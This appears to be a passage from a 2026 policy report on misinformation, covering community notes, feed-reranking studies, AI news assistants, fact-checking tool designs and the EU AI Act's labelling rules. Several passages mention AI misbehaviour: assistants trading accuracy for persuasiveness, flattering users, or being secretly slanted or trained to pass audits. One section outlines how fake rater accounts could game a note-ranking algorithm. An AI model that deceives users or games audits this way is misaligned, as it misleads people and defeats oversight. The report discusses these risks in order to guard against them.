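The other worry is that a few AI contributors write a large share of the notes. Indicator calculated that eight of them wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Twitter had presented the programme as a way to broaden the range of voices correcting misinformation. Humans still decide which notes appear, but they can only approve notes that a person or an AI has proposed. If one company's model misses a type of falsehood, volunteers have to notice it and write the notes themselves. They still do this fairly often, as 30% of posts with published notes in June had no AI proposal.

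### Changing the order of real feeds

Notes affect a feed's order only by discouraging reactions to posts. To test the effects of the order itself, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) built a browser extension that rearranged people's X feeds without the company's help. They reported the results in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, and the work appeared in *Science* in 2025.

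The extension sent each batch of posts to a server, where a language model checked them for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A political post with at least four of them counted as polarising. The extension pushed these posts far down the feed for one group and inserted extra ones for another. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds kept their original order. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans completed the study, which consisted of three days of normal use followed by seven of altered feeds.

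People who saw fewer polarising posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to about three years of rising partisan hostility in the United States. While scrolling, people who saw fewer of these posts also felt about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad on a 100-point scale, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey. Most participants noticed no change in their feeds.

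A shift of two degrees is small, and nobody knows whether it would grow or fade over a year. The study also didn't measure what people knew, so it can't show whether a calmer feed leaves them better informed. But the effect was clearer than those of broader changes to feeds. Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 election, which switched users to a chronological feed or altered how much they saw from like-minded sources, found no effect on polarisation. Among studies that showed people more content from the other side, some found that it reduced polarisation and others that it increased it. Targeting the content itself probably works better than changing which sources people see.

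This kind of filter offers limited protection against deliberate manipulation because it screens posts for tone and attitude. Polite posts from a network of AI accounts repeating the same false claim would pass, and an operator could keep rewording hostile posts until they passed too.

### Friction and a choice of rankings

Friction slows sharing without judging the content. In 2020, Twitter began asking people who were about to repost an article they hadn't opened whether they wanted to read it first, and WhatsApp restricts the forwarding of messages that have already been forwarded many times. A forwarding limit could have slowed the Metro Bank rumours described earlier. But it would slow a true warning just as much, and automated accounts can click through a prompt. Friction therefore works best as a cap on how fast anything can spread, combined with some limit on the number of accounts.

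Middleware is third-party software that sits between a platform and its users and ranks the posts in their feeds. A user might choose a ranking from a newspaper, a university or a church. An attacker would then have to study many ranking formulas instead of one, and no single company would decide what everybody sees. The social network Bluesky already lets users pick feeds that other people have built.

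The extension that Piccardi and colleagues built was in effect middleware, and it shows the practical difficulties of that approach. It worked only in a desktop browser, so participants had to avoid the phone app. It could freely move posts down the feed, but it couldn't access all of X's posts, so any polarising posts it added had to come from other participants' feeds. It added about three seconds to the feed's first load and sent everything on the screen to an outside server, which requires a lot of trust in a third party. People might also choose rankings that flatter them. Middleware would spread power more widely, but it wouldn't by itself make feeds more accurate.

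### Organised raters and fake agreement

Attackers can try to hide a good note or publish a bad one. Hiding a good note is easier, and it has already happened. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a conspiracy account called Shadow of Ezra that asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to mark a note on one of its posts as unhelpful. The note had been public, but it lost that status about a day later. Researchers at the Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and one other.

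Truong and colleagues simulated such attacks by running X's published code on artificial ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. The software is designed to ignore people whose ratings rarely match the final result, and this filter worked while fewer than about 10% of raters were dishonest. When around 12% were dishonest and consistently marked down every good note, they shifted the apparent consensus so far that the filter no longer caught them, and the only notes that got through were unhelpful.

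An attacker targeting one note doesn't need to recruit 12% of all raters on X, which would be hard. In the sample that Li and Bakker studied, half of the human-written notes had 51 ratings or fewer, so a few dozen loyal subscribers could make a difference. Even when all raters were honest and rating patterns were realistic, the formula left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished in the simulations.

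AI makes the reverse attack more plausible. An operator could run two sets of accounts for a few months, one rating notes as typical left-leaning users do and the other as typical right-leaning users do, and then have both approve the same false note. Because the software infers viewpoints only from behaviour, it would treat this as agreement between opponents. Truong and colleagues simulated only raters who mark down good notes, so their results don't show how well the filter would resist this attack.

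In the worked example, Note C had the support of the right and an intercept of 0.30. If two fake accounts with a left-leaning history also rated it helpful, the intercept would rise to about 0.44 and X would publish it. With 50 genuine ratings split in the same way, it would take about seven fake accounts. The real software has further checks, and genuine raters could later vote the note down, but so few fake accounts are needed that the defence depends heavily on who can become a rater. Meta requires an account more than six months old and either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication, which a patient operator can arrange in bulk. Personhood credentials are fairly well suited to screening raters, because raters are a small group of volunteers and people who stay out can still post.

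### When both camps are wrong

Bridging measures agreement, and people who disagree about politics can share a false belief. Bridging may then reject a note that corrects the belief or approve one that repeats it. The evidence so far on published notes is reassuring. Miller and colleagues cite a study that judged 97% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. But there are plenty of authoritative sources on vaccines, and the study predates AI note writers.

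The AI writers bring a new version of this problem, because X trained one of the Community Writer's models on what raters had found helpful. In the persuasion experiments described earlier, chatbots became less accurate as they became more persuasive. AI-written notes could likewise become less accurate if raters reward notes that merely sound neutral and well sourced. The Community Writer checks whether its sources support its notes on pictures and videos, but Miller and colleagues report only how often raters approved its notes, not how often the notes were true. Independently checking the accuracy of a random sample would be fairly cheap.

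AI notes also depend on the work of journalists and fact-checkers. The R Street Institute found that the notes often cite Reuters, the BBC and fact-checkers such as Snopes and PolitiFact. Meta ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States when it introduced notes. If platforms stop paying for professional fact-checking because notes seem to replace it, the notes will eventually have fewer sources to cite.

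A more common failure is that a true note stays hidden because one camp won't accept it. In the R Street Institute's data, X published only 5.7% of human-written notes on politics and 15.8% of AI-written ones. Lowering the threshold for publication would let through more true political notes, but also more partisan ones, and broad trust in the system probably depends on keeping the partisan ones out.

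### Why a platform would bother

Platforms have adopted notes readily. Meta, TikTok and YouTube all have versions, and Meta is preparing to extend its own to 16 Latin American countries. Volunteers write and rate the notes for free, and a company that leaves the decision to them can avoid accusations of bias. Notes also reduce engagement only slightly if the platform doesn't demote the post. Meta promises that a note won't limit how widely a post can spread, though it currently doesn't show ads next to noted posts.

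Platforms would be harder to persuade to reorder the main feed, because they charge advertisers for engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, visits, likes or reposts when they moved polarising posts down the feed. But that part of the study had only 727 people and lasted one week, so it could easily have missed a loss of 1% or 2%, which would be a lot of money for a large platform. They also found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that polarising posts drew no more than moderate political ones. A platform might therefore be able to demote the most hostile posts without losing much revenue, as long as it left other political posts in place.

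## Can AI assistants become dependable sources and checkers?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini are probably already dependable enough for narrow jobs like comparing a quotation with its source. They are less dependable when they summarise the news. Only the person who asked sees an assistant's answer, so other readers can't correct it with a note, as they can with a post that thousands of people see. Assistants are also drawing readers away from the publishers whose reporting they use.

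### From a list of links to one answer

A traditional search engine lists pages and lets the reader choose among them. An assistant chooses the sources, combines them and writes one answer, so the company behind it does part of an editor's job.

*AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports a survey in six countries in which 51% of people used an AI assistant every week. In the previous week, 38% had used AI to get information, up from 11% in 2024. People also get AI answers without asking for them, and 57% had seen one in a search engine. Only 9% used AI for news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found a similar figure, 10%, across a larger group of countries, where just 1% of people called AI their main source of news.

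People use AI mostly for convenience. When asked why they use it, 64% of respondents chose faster and easier answers, and 21% chose more reliable information. But 75% of people who ask assistants factual questions trust the answers.

AI assistants' choice of sources can be fairly arbitrary. For *Revealed* (2026), the British think tank IPPR put 100 news queries to four AI tools. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC, Britain's most trusted news outlet, which has tried to block AI companies from its content. Google's AI summaries cited it for about half of the queries. ChatGPT cited the Guardian, which has licensing agreements with AI companies, in 58% of its answers. The test was small, but it suggests that a contract or a technical block can determine which journalism people see.

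Publishers also lose visitors. According to IPPR, Google users are about half as likely to click on a news link when an AI summary appears. Reuters Institute's *The information ecosystem is being redrawn by AI* reports that Google sent publishers a third less traffic in the year to November 2025, and that news executives expect a further fall of 43% over three years. If the executives are right, publishers will have less than two-fifths of the search traffic they had before these declines.

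Readers of AI answers often can't tell whose work the answers draw on. *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) tested four AI models on Canadian news. With web search on, 52% of responses linked to a Canadian site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. When the researchers asked for the outlet's name, the models gave it at least 74% of the time. Companies could fix much of this problem by making models name their sources by default.

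### How often assistants get the news wrong

The largest test of news answers comes from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems such as invented details or outdated information (EBU, 2025).

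The 20% figure is the better guide to how often the facts were wrong, because the 45% figure includes answers with poor sourcing. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. The broadcasters' own journalists graded the answers, and the broadcasters compete with AI companies for audiences.

The results are more than a year old, and companies have replaced the models since then. The EBU had already found some improvement on an earlier BBC study, so today's assistants may well do better. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has started a series of reports on how far people can trust chatbots, beginning with *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. A series is useful because companies change their assistants so often that a single audit soon goes out of date.

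Some of the bad information that AI assistants repeat is deliberately misleading. Reporters Without Borders (RSF) found chatbots passing on material from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). An assistant that quotes such an outlet accurately can still mislead the user.

### What a guessing rate measures

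Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them hard factual questions on a wide range of subjects. It then calculates how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer:

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions the model didn't answer correctly

Artificial Analysis reports a "hallucination rate" for AI models. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

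A rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of Astra's answers are false. The table shows what the rates mean for three models. Only one model answered a larger share of questions correctly than Astra. The share correct for Opus is an estimate from its overall score, which appears to be the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Share of its answers that are correct |
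|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 65% | About 17% | About 17% | About 79% |

Opus answers the most questions correctly of the three, but Argon would be safer for someone who can't check the answers. For a researcher who will check everything, Opus's extra correct answers may be worth the extra mistakes. The guessing rate means little without the share of questions answered correctly, because a model that never answered anything would have a guessing rate of zero. Artificial Analysis (2026) includes both measures in its overall index and gives the share answered correctly twice the weight.

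These questions are also harder than most of what people ask, because the firm removed the ones that had become too easy. The rate doesn't show whether an assistant summarises an article fairly or picks good sources, which were the weaknesses in the EBU's study. Gemini did worst in that study in 2025, while Google's newer models guess least on the firm's test. Google has probably improved a great deal, and the two tests probably also measure rather different things.

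### Five designs for checking tools

An assistant can also check what other people have written. In December 2025, Forethought sketched five designs for such tools, which it wants in use before people's habits around AI settle.

The first is the web-wide system of notes mentioned earlier. A note could appear at once based on an AI prediction, which readers' ratings would later confirm or overrule.

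Rhetoric highlighting deals with smaller faults. Software would split an article into its stated and implied claims, fetch the works it cites, and underline passages that exaggerate or misrepresent those works. A writer could also run the tool before publishing. Forethought also suggests a button that checks whether a cited paper supports the claim, which seems the easiest part to build and test.

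Reliability tracking would use software to score public figures on their past statements. It would check factual claims against primary sources, predictions against events, and promises against what the person did. Assessing one person might cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars. People who scored badly might sue, so Forethought recommends publishing the method in full.

The fourth design tests AI systems themselves. In a "flip test", a tester asks a model the same question twice, changing only which side benefits. For example, the tester could describe the same misconduct by the model's own developer and by a rival, and check whether the model judges the two companies differently. Other tests would measure whether a model flatters users, or whether events it rates 80% likely happen about 80% of the time.

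The most ambitious design would trace claims to their evidence, whereas signed records such as C2PA's trace the history of a file. A reader could click on a statistic in a news story and see the report it came from, the survey behind the report and the assumptions behind the survey. The system could also detect when ten articles all depend on one blog post. But errors add up along the chain. If software follows each link correctly 95% of the time, it will get a five-link chain entirely right only 77% of the time.

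### What the checks would cost

Forethought estimated that a note would take about 1,000 tokens to write and cost between 1 and 10 cents. For highlighting, it assumed that a person reads 600 sentences an hour and that software makes five checks on each, using 1,000 tokens per check. That comes to 3 million tokens per hour of reading, which Forethought estimated would cost at least $1 and possibly tens or hundreds of dollars.

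The table uses prices from autumn 2026. AI companies charge less for text a model reads than for text it writes, so the last column assumes that the model reads nine-tenths of the 3 million tokens and writes the rest.

| Model | Price per million tokens read / written | Writing a note | Reading 10,000 tokens of sources, then writing it | Highlighting an hour's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.01 | $0.03 | $8 |
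| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 / $20 | $0.02 | $0.06 | $17 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $0.04 | $0.12 | $34 |

The cost estimate for notes is reasonable, although it leaves out reading the sources, which costs more than writing the note. Even at 12 cents, a note on a post with 10,000 readers costs about a thousandth of a cent per reader. Checking every post would still be wasteful, since most have hardly any readers.

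Highlighting remains too expensive for most individuals, at roughly $250 to $1,000 a month for an hour a day. Companies charge about 95% less for text that a model has just processed, and since the five checks would mostly reread the same page, that discount could cut Carbon's $17 to about $7. A publisher could instead check each page once for all its readers, for 28 cents to $1.12 per page. Cheaper models are also improving. GPT-6.2 Sol matches OpenAI's previous top model on Artificial Analysis' overall index at about 15% of the cost per task.

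### From sketches to working tools

Notes are the most developed, because AI already writes about half of those that X publishes, although X still waits for human ratings instead of relying on a prediction. The guessing rate is a partial version of the tests for AI systems. According to the Reuters Institute, a third of people who use chatbots for news have asked one to assess a source, which is an improvised form of reliability tracking. They rely on whatever information the model has about that source, with no published method or record to inspect.

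In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) look further ahead, to AI agents that gather and produce knowledge with little human input. They are researchers at Google, which sells such systems. They want an agent to show which sources and tools it used, how it weighed conflicting evidence, and what would make its conclusion wrong. Agents would carry signed credentials naming their owner and model, and would log their exchanges in a standard form. If two agents disagreed, a third could examine both logs.

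Marchal and colleagues acknowledge a serious weakness in this plan. A model's explanation of its reasoning often doesn't describe how it reached the answer, and a detailed explanation can make people trust the system more than they should. A list of sources is safer in this respect because anyone can check whether a cited page contains a quotation, however the model arrived at it.

They also propose "knowledge sanctuaries", collections of human-vetted scientific, historical and cultural material that libraries and universities would protect. Agents could consult them if the open web filled with unreliable AI text.

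### Shared errors

If most people rely on a few models, one mistake can reach nearly everyone. Asking a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, only one false claim in a thousand gets past all three. But if all three miss the same 5% of false claims, perhaps because they were trained on the same web pages, at least 50 in a thousand get through.

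Models can also mislead each other. Marchal and colleagues imagine an agent that finds a fictional story about a company's collapse on social media and reports it as news. Other agents repeat the report, and soon it seems to have many independent sources.

Current models differ in how often they guess and which sources they use. But models that use different newspapers may still have the same gaps in their knowledge of a subject that few people have written about. Tracing claims to their evidence looks like the best way to counter the false-collapse story, because every version would lead back to the same post. Newspapers that print the same news agency report also share its errors, but the agency can send all of them a correction. An assistant, however, has no routine way to tell earlier users that it misinformed them, although the company that runs it could build one for people with accounts.

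### Bias and control by owners

Assistants reflect political, cultural and other biases in their training, and flip tests could expose many of them. Deliberate interference by an owner is harder to deal with. A newspaper owner who wants to slant coverage has to get it past editors and reporters, who may object or resign, but the owner of an assistant could change millions of answers with one hidden instruction.

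In an eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues, hidden persuasion barely changed anyone's views. This is somewhat reassuring, but the trial didn't test omission, and users have nothing to notice if an assistant never mentions a scandal.

Outside testers could catch some of this by regularly asking assistants about subjects in which their owners have an interest. They would need to keep their questions private, or a company could train its model to pass. Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its index on tests with private questions or answers. The testers would also have to test the public version and retest it after every update. IPPR suggests standard "nutrition labels" showing where AI news answers come from, which would at least make a missing source like the BBC easier to spot.

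### The appearance of neutrality

A score such as "82% reliable" is less objective than it looks, because someone has to decide which statements to sample, which sources to treat as correct and how to read a vague promise. A politician who makes 90 trivial true claims and 10 important false ones could score 90%. People can also raise their scores by saying only safe, boring things.

Forethought's remedies are to let users inspect the method, choose which sources they trust and see which subjects are disputed. These would help people who look, but most won't. If everyone picks their own sources, the tool may also give each side a score it already agrees with. Rating each claim separately, with the evidence attached, seems more defensible than giving a person a single score, but it would be less convenient, and convenience is the main reason people use these tools.

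### Losing the habit of checking

People who let AI do their checking may get worse at it. Marchal and colleagues point out that this decline could take years to show up, and the models will have changed by then, so good evidence will be hard to get. They would like assistants to ask for a user's own view before offering to do the work, at least for users who want that. This is a sensible feature for a school, but a person who wants to know whether a rumour about a bank is true will probably find it annoying and may switch to an assistant that just answers.

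Most people checked few claims even before AI, so it is probably more important to protect the checking skills of journalists, librarians and other professionals. A newsroom could have staff check a random sample of claims without AI each month and compare their results with the AI's. That would keep the staff in practice and measure the AI's error rate.

Some users still check chatbot answers. The Reuters Institute reports that people who click through from a chatbot to a news source are more likely than search users to say they want to verify the information or learn about the source.

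### Who pays for the reporting?

AI checkers depend on published reporting, as the notes on X do. If an AI company answers a question with a newspaper's reporting and the reader never visits the newspaper, the newspaper earns nothing from that reader and may not be able to pay for the next story. But if publishers refuse to supply AI companies, people who ask AI assistants questions may get answers without that reporting. The BBC's attempt to block AI companies, for example, kept its reporting out of ChatGPT.

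Paying for the checking tools themselves looks easier. Forethought suggests starting with customers who lose money when they are misled, such as investors who trade on companies' statements, or with professionals such as journal editors. Tools built for them could later reach everyone through browsers and social networks.

To support reporting, IPPR wants AI companies to negotiate collective licences that cover a wide range of publishers, and it wants public money to fund an AI news service led by the BBC. The service would give people an alternative to the companies' assistants, though it would need protection from government pressure.

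Collective licences would spread money across publishers only if the payment formula were designed to do so. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, reports that in IPPR's test an average of 34% of each tool's news citations went to a single brand. If AI companies paid per citation, a few national titles would collect most of the money, even for stories a local paper uncovered. Paying whoever reported a story first would be fairer, but it would require a system for tracing each story to its origin, which is the hardest of Forethought's five designs to build.

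## What does European law now require?

The EU's AI Act now requires organisations that make AI systems or use them professionally to tell people when they are dealing with AI, to put machine-readable marks on AI output, and to label deepfakes and some AI-written text. Social networks have no duty under the Act to keep the marks, although the Digital Services Act puts some pressure on the largest ones.

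The duties are in Article 50 of the Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

| Duty | Who has it | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | Provider | Cases where it is obvious |
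| Mark AI-made or AI-altered text, images, audio and video | Provider | Standard editing and minor changes |
| Tell people that a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric data | Deployer | None beyond police work |
| Label deepfakes | Deployer | Lighter rules for art and satire |
| Label AI-written text on matters of public interest | Deployer | Human review plus editorial responsibility |

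Each duty also has an exception for detecting or investigating crime.

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Providers have to design chatbots, voice assistants and AI agents so that people learn at the start that they are dealing with AI. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough. One prominent notice will usually do, but the European Commission thinks AI companions and systems that give financial or health advice will probably need to repeat it. No notice is needed when it is obvious that people are dealing with AI, but this exception is narrow. A coding assistant sold only to professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot open to the public doesn't.

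Agents must also disclose whom they are acting for, and the guidelines suggest that the EU's digital identity wallets could help to prove it.

The duty extends to AI bots on social networks that interact with people. On paper, this outlaws much of what an AI swarm would do. An operator who builds a swarm from an open-weight model will leave out the notice, so the rule is more useful against companies that sell such software openly.

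### Marks that machines can read

A provider must mark its output and offer a way to detect the marks. The duty doesn't cover computer code, single words or messages that only machines read. It also exempts spelling corrections, noise removal and translations, but not summaries. Anthropic's text watermark, which shows up strongly in translations, therefore goes further than the law requires.

Article 50 requires companies to inform people by the time they first see the content. For marks, the European Commission interprets this as the moment someone decides to check for one, so a person who scrolls past a marked picture learns nothing from the mark. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls this "Machine-Only Transparency". The criticism is fair, though marks are also meant for platforms, journalists and researchers, and deepfakes also need a visible label.

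### Labels on deepfakes and public-interest text

The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, which covers an invented speech by a politician but not a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive, so an advertisement that uses AI to make a product look better than it is can also count.

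Works that are evidently artistic or satirical still need a disclosure, but it can appear somewhere less intrusive, such as the opening credits. If a work both informs and entertains, the normal rule applies.

Deployers must also label AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters such as politics or public health. For example, a newspaper must label an AI summary of its article on a town council's decision. It can leave out the label if a person has reviewed the summary and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must check the facts, and the exemption no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after the review.

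This exemption seems sensible, because it rewards verification and spares careful newsrooms the loss of trust that AI labels cause. But it will be hard to police, because the code of practice that accompanies Article 50 doesn't require publishers to document each review. An authority may therefore struggle to show that an editor only skimmed a text.

A news summary that a chatbot gives to one user doesn't count as published. The chatbot can therefore get the news wrong without breaching Article 50, as long as users know it is an AI and the text is marked as AI-generated.

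### Dates, fines and early enforcement

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. Providers whose generative systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add marks and detection tools, but got no extra time for the other duties. Nobody has to mark or label deepfakes made before 2 August, but AI text generated earlier needs a label if its deployer publishes it after 2 August without human review.

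The Commission approved the text of its guidelines on 20 July, which gave companies just 13 days to study its final interpretation before the duties began. But the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) said the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all the EU's languages.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a company with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

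A separate ban took effect on 2 December. It covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover. EU law forbids this content outright because a label would do little for the victim.

The Commission's AI Office supervises marking by companies that build products on their own general-purpose models, which should include most of the large AI developers. National authorities handle most other cases, and anyone can complain to them. Poland's authority started work on 28 October and was the first in the EU to be fully set up, according to the Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). The Polish authority can inspect companies, order them to correct or stop using a system, and fine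 them. Common EU standards for marking were still unfinished.

Independent tests give a partial picture of compliance. Nearly all the test files in the September audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues carried machine-readable marks, even though the deadline for older systems was still more than two months away. But more than half of the large providers that Indicator and WITNESS checked in August appeared to have no public detection tool. If they still have none, that would now be hard to reconcile with the law. Missing labels in ordinary feeds are weaker evidence of lawbreaking, because Article 50 doesn't apply to everyone who posts a deepfake.

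### How the code of practice was made

Article 50 requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, but it doesn't prescribe a technique. A voluntary code fills in the details. Six independent experts appointed by the AI Office began writing it in September 2025. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes three rounds of consultation with over 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society, rightsholders and member states. The experts published the final version on 10 June 2026. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, later judged it adequate.

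The experts made the rules for text stricter as they drafted the code. An earlier draft allowed providers to rely on logs or fingerprints where watermarks and metadata were unreliable, according to the legal news site Mondaq. In the final code, logs and fingerprints are optional additions that can't satisfy the law by themselves. The experts also dropped a provenance certificate, another alternative to text watermarks (PPC Land, 2026).

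The final code is more lenient than the draft towards companies that make AI models. The draft expected them to build marking into their models, while the final code only encourages it. Article 50 applies to finished AI systems, not to models on their own, so a developer who publishes only a model's weights may have no duty to mark anything. The duty falls on whoever builds an app with those weights.

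### What the code asks for

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) uses "will" for what signatories must do and "encouraged" or "may" for what is optional.

AI companies that sign the code will put two layers of marking on images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs, because no single technique is good enough yet. The first layer is digitally signed, timestamped metadata. IPTC (2026) notes that only C2PA currently meets this description, although the code doesn't name it. The second layer is a watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words). One layer is also enough for a closed device such as a car's navigation system.

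Signatories will also provide free detection tools. They must delete uploads immediately after checking them and show whether a result comes from metadata or a watermark. They may restrict text detectors to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers, because the results can mislead. If a company retires a detector, its replacement must also recognise older marks.

The next deadline is 2 February 2027, when signatories' detectors have to work together. One option is a publicly readable "signpost" in each file that points to the right detector. A platform could then check each post with that detector alone. Running every company's detector on every post multiplies false alarms. Another option is a shared detector that any signatory can join.

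The code sets no maximum error rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies can test their marks against their own benchmarks. They are supposed to make marks that withstand paraphrasing and word substitution, but only as far as is technically feasible. A text watermark as fragile as OpenAI's might therefore comply if nobody could do much better.

Deployers who sign will use a free EU icon or an equivalent label built around the letters "AI". The icon has "generated" and "modified" versions because user tests in several countries found that the extra word made it clearer. The label must appear at the start of a video and again after interruptions such as advertising breaks. An audio deepfake normally needs a spoken disclaimer.

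Bontcheva and colleagues state that a label describes how content was made, not whether to trust it. Many viewers probably won't make that distinction, as the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggested, and a clearer icon may not change that.

### Who signed and who didn't

Signing the code makes it easier for a company to demonstrate compliance, but doesn't prove that it complies. Authorities will mainly check whether signatories are following the code. Companies that don't sign have to justify their own methods and should expect more questions.

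By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission. Of these, 103 signed the section for AI providers and 219 signed the section for deployers, so 56 signed both. The total counts seven offices of the advertising agency McCann separately, so it slightly overstates the breadth of support.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the section for providers but not the section for deployers. Signatories of the deployer section include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania, the European Court of Auditors and several Greek and Lithuanian news sites.

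Amazon, Apple, Adobe, Midjourney, ElevenLabs, TikTok and xAI are not on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. They must still comply with Article 50 where it applies to them, and some, including Adobe, Apple and ElevenLabs, already support C2PA or SynthID. xAI's absence is more worrying because its Grok model is built into X, which labelled the smallest share of test files in September.

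Google and Meta criticised the wider rules when they signed. Massin, Google's head of government affairs for the EU institutions, warned that adding rules while the technology is still developing could harm Europe's competitiveness, and that overlapping labels could confuse people. Meta warned that the growing number of labels and disclosures could overwhelm people, according to PPC Land. In 2025, Meta had refused to sign the EU's separate code on general-purpose AI models.

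Research on labels partly supports the worry about confusion. But the section that both companies signed mainly concerns marks that viewers don't see, and a common icon should reduce the number of different labels. The companies' warning about timing is stronger for text, where the code requires a technique that still fails after modest editing.

### What Article 50 leaves out

A platform that only carries other people's content isn't a deployer under the Act. The European Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, but can't penalise them under Article 50 if they don't. So if an AI company marks a video correctly and a social network then strips out the metadata, neither has broken this part of the law.

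Private individuals don't have to label deepfakes that they post on social media for personal reasons, though an earlier draft of the guidelines reportedly would have required them to label any they posted publicly. People who regularly earn money from their posts count as professionals, so an influencer has to label a fake video of a mayor, while a resident with no commercial interest doesn't. Authorities may find it hard to tell which of the two runs an anonymous account. In both cases, the company whose AI made the video has to mark it.

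The Act also does not address false stories that involve no AI, such as the WhatsApp rumours about Metro Bank. It does not require cameras to sign genuine photographs, or AI companies to record a file's full history.

### The Digital Services Act and the Democracy Shield

The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections and public debate. One of the measures the law lists is to mark realistic fakes prominently. In this respect it is broader than Article 50, because it includes fakes made with any software, even ordinary photo editors. But a platform can argue that other measures reduce the risk well enough.

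The same law requires platforms to explain the main factors that determine what they recommend, and the largest platforms must offer at least one version of the feed that isn't based on profiling the user. It doesn't require platforms to use bridging-based ranking or let outside developers rank posts.

A case against Meta may show how far regulators can make platforms change their designs. PPC Land reports that on 10 July 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook breaks the law. It objected to infinite scrolling, autoplay and the recommendation systems. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of Meta's annual turnover. The case concerns addiction, not accuracy, but a remedy could change the software that decides which posts spread.

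The European Democracy Shield, which the Commission presented in November 2025, is a policy plan, not a law, and doesn't itself oblige platforms to change their feeds. It includes a European Centre for Democratic Resilience to help countries share information, support for a network of fact-checkers, and a protocol under the Digital Services Act for coordinating responses to large information attacks. If an attack like the one in Southport happened in the EU, better coordination might help officials respond faster than British officials did.

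### How much of the advice became law

The code follows the advice on marking most closely. Young and colleagues recommended combining signed records with watermarks, and the code makes that combination the normal requirement for pictures, sound and video. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, and companies can switch to a better technique if they can prove it works. These provisions bring the code close to the correctable kind of rule that Collingridge favoured.

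For text, the law arguably requires more than the technology can do. Allowing logs as an alternative to watermarks would have avoided some of the weaknesses of watermarks, but it would have considerably reduced privacy.

Lawmakers did much less about distribution. Verification experts have long asked social networks to keep provenance data, but the AI Act only encourages them to do so. This is probably the most damaging compromise, because most people see AI content on platforms and not in the tools that made it. Article 50 does not cover proof of personhood for social media accounts, new ranking methods or accuracy standards for AI assistants. Caution is easier to defend for these measures, since the evidence is thinner and a badly designed mandate could do more harm.

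TikTok's labelled downloads suggest that keeping the marks is practical. The Commission might not need a new law to press for this. It could argue that a very large platform that deletes the marks, and offers no equally good way to recognise fakes, has failed in its duty under the Digital Services Act to reduce a systemic risk.

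## What have governments in North America and Asia done?

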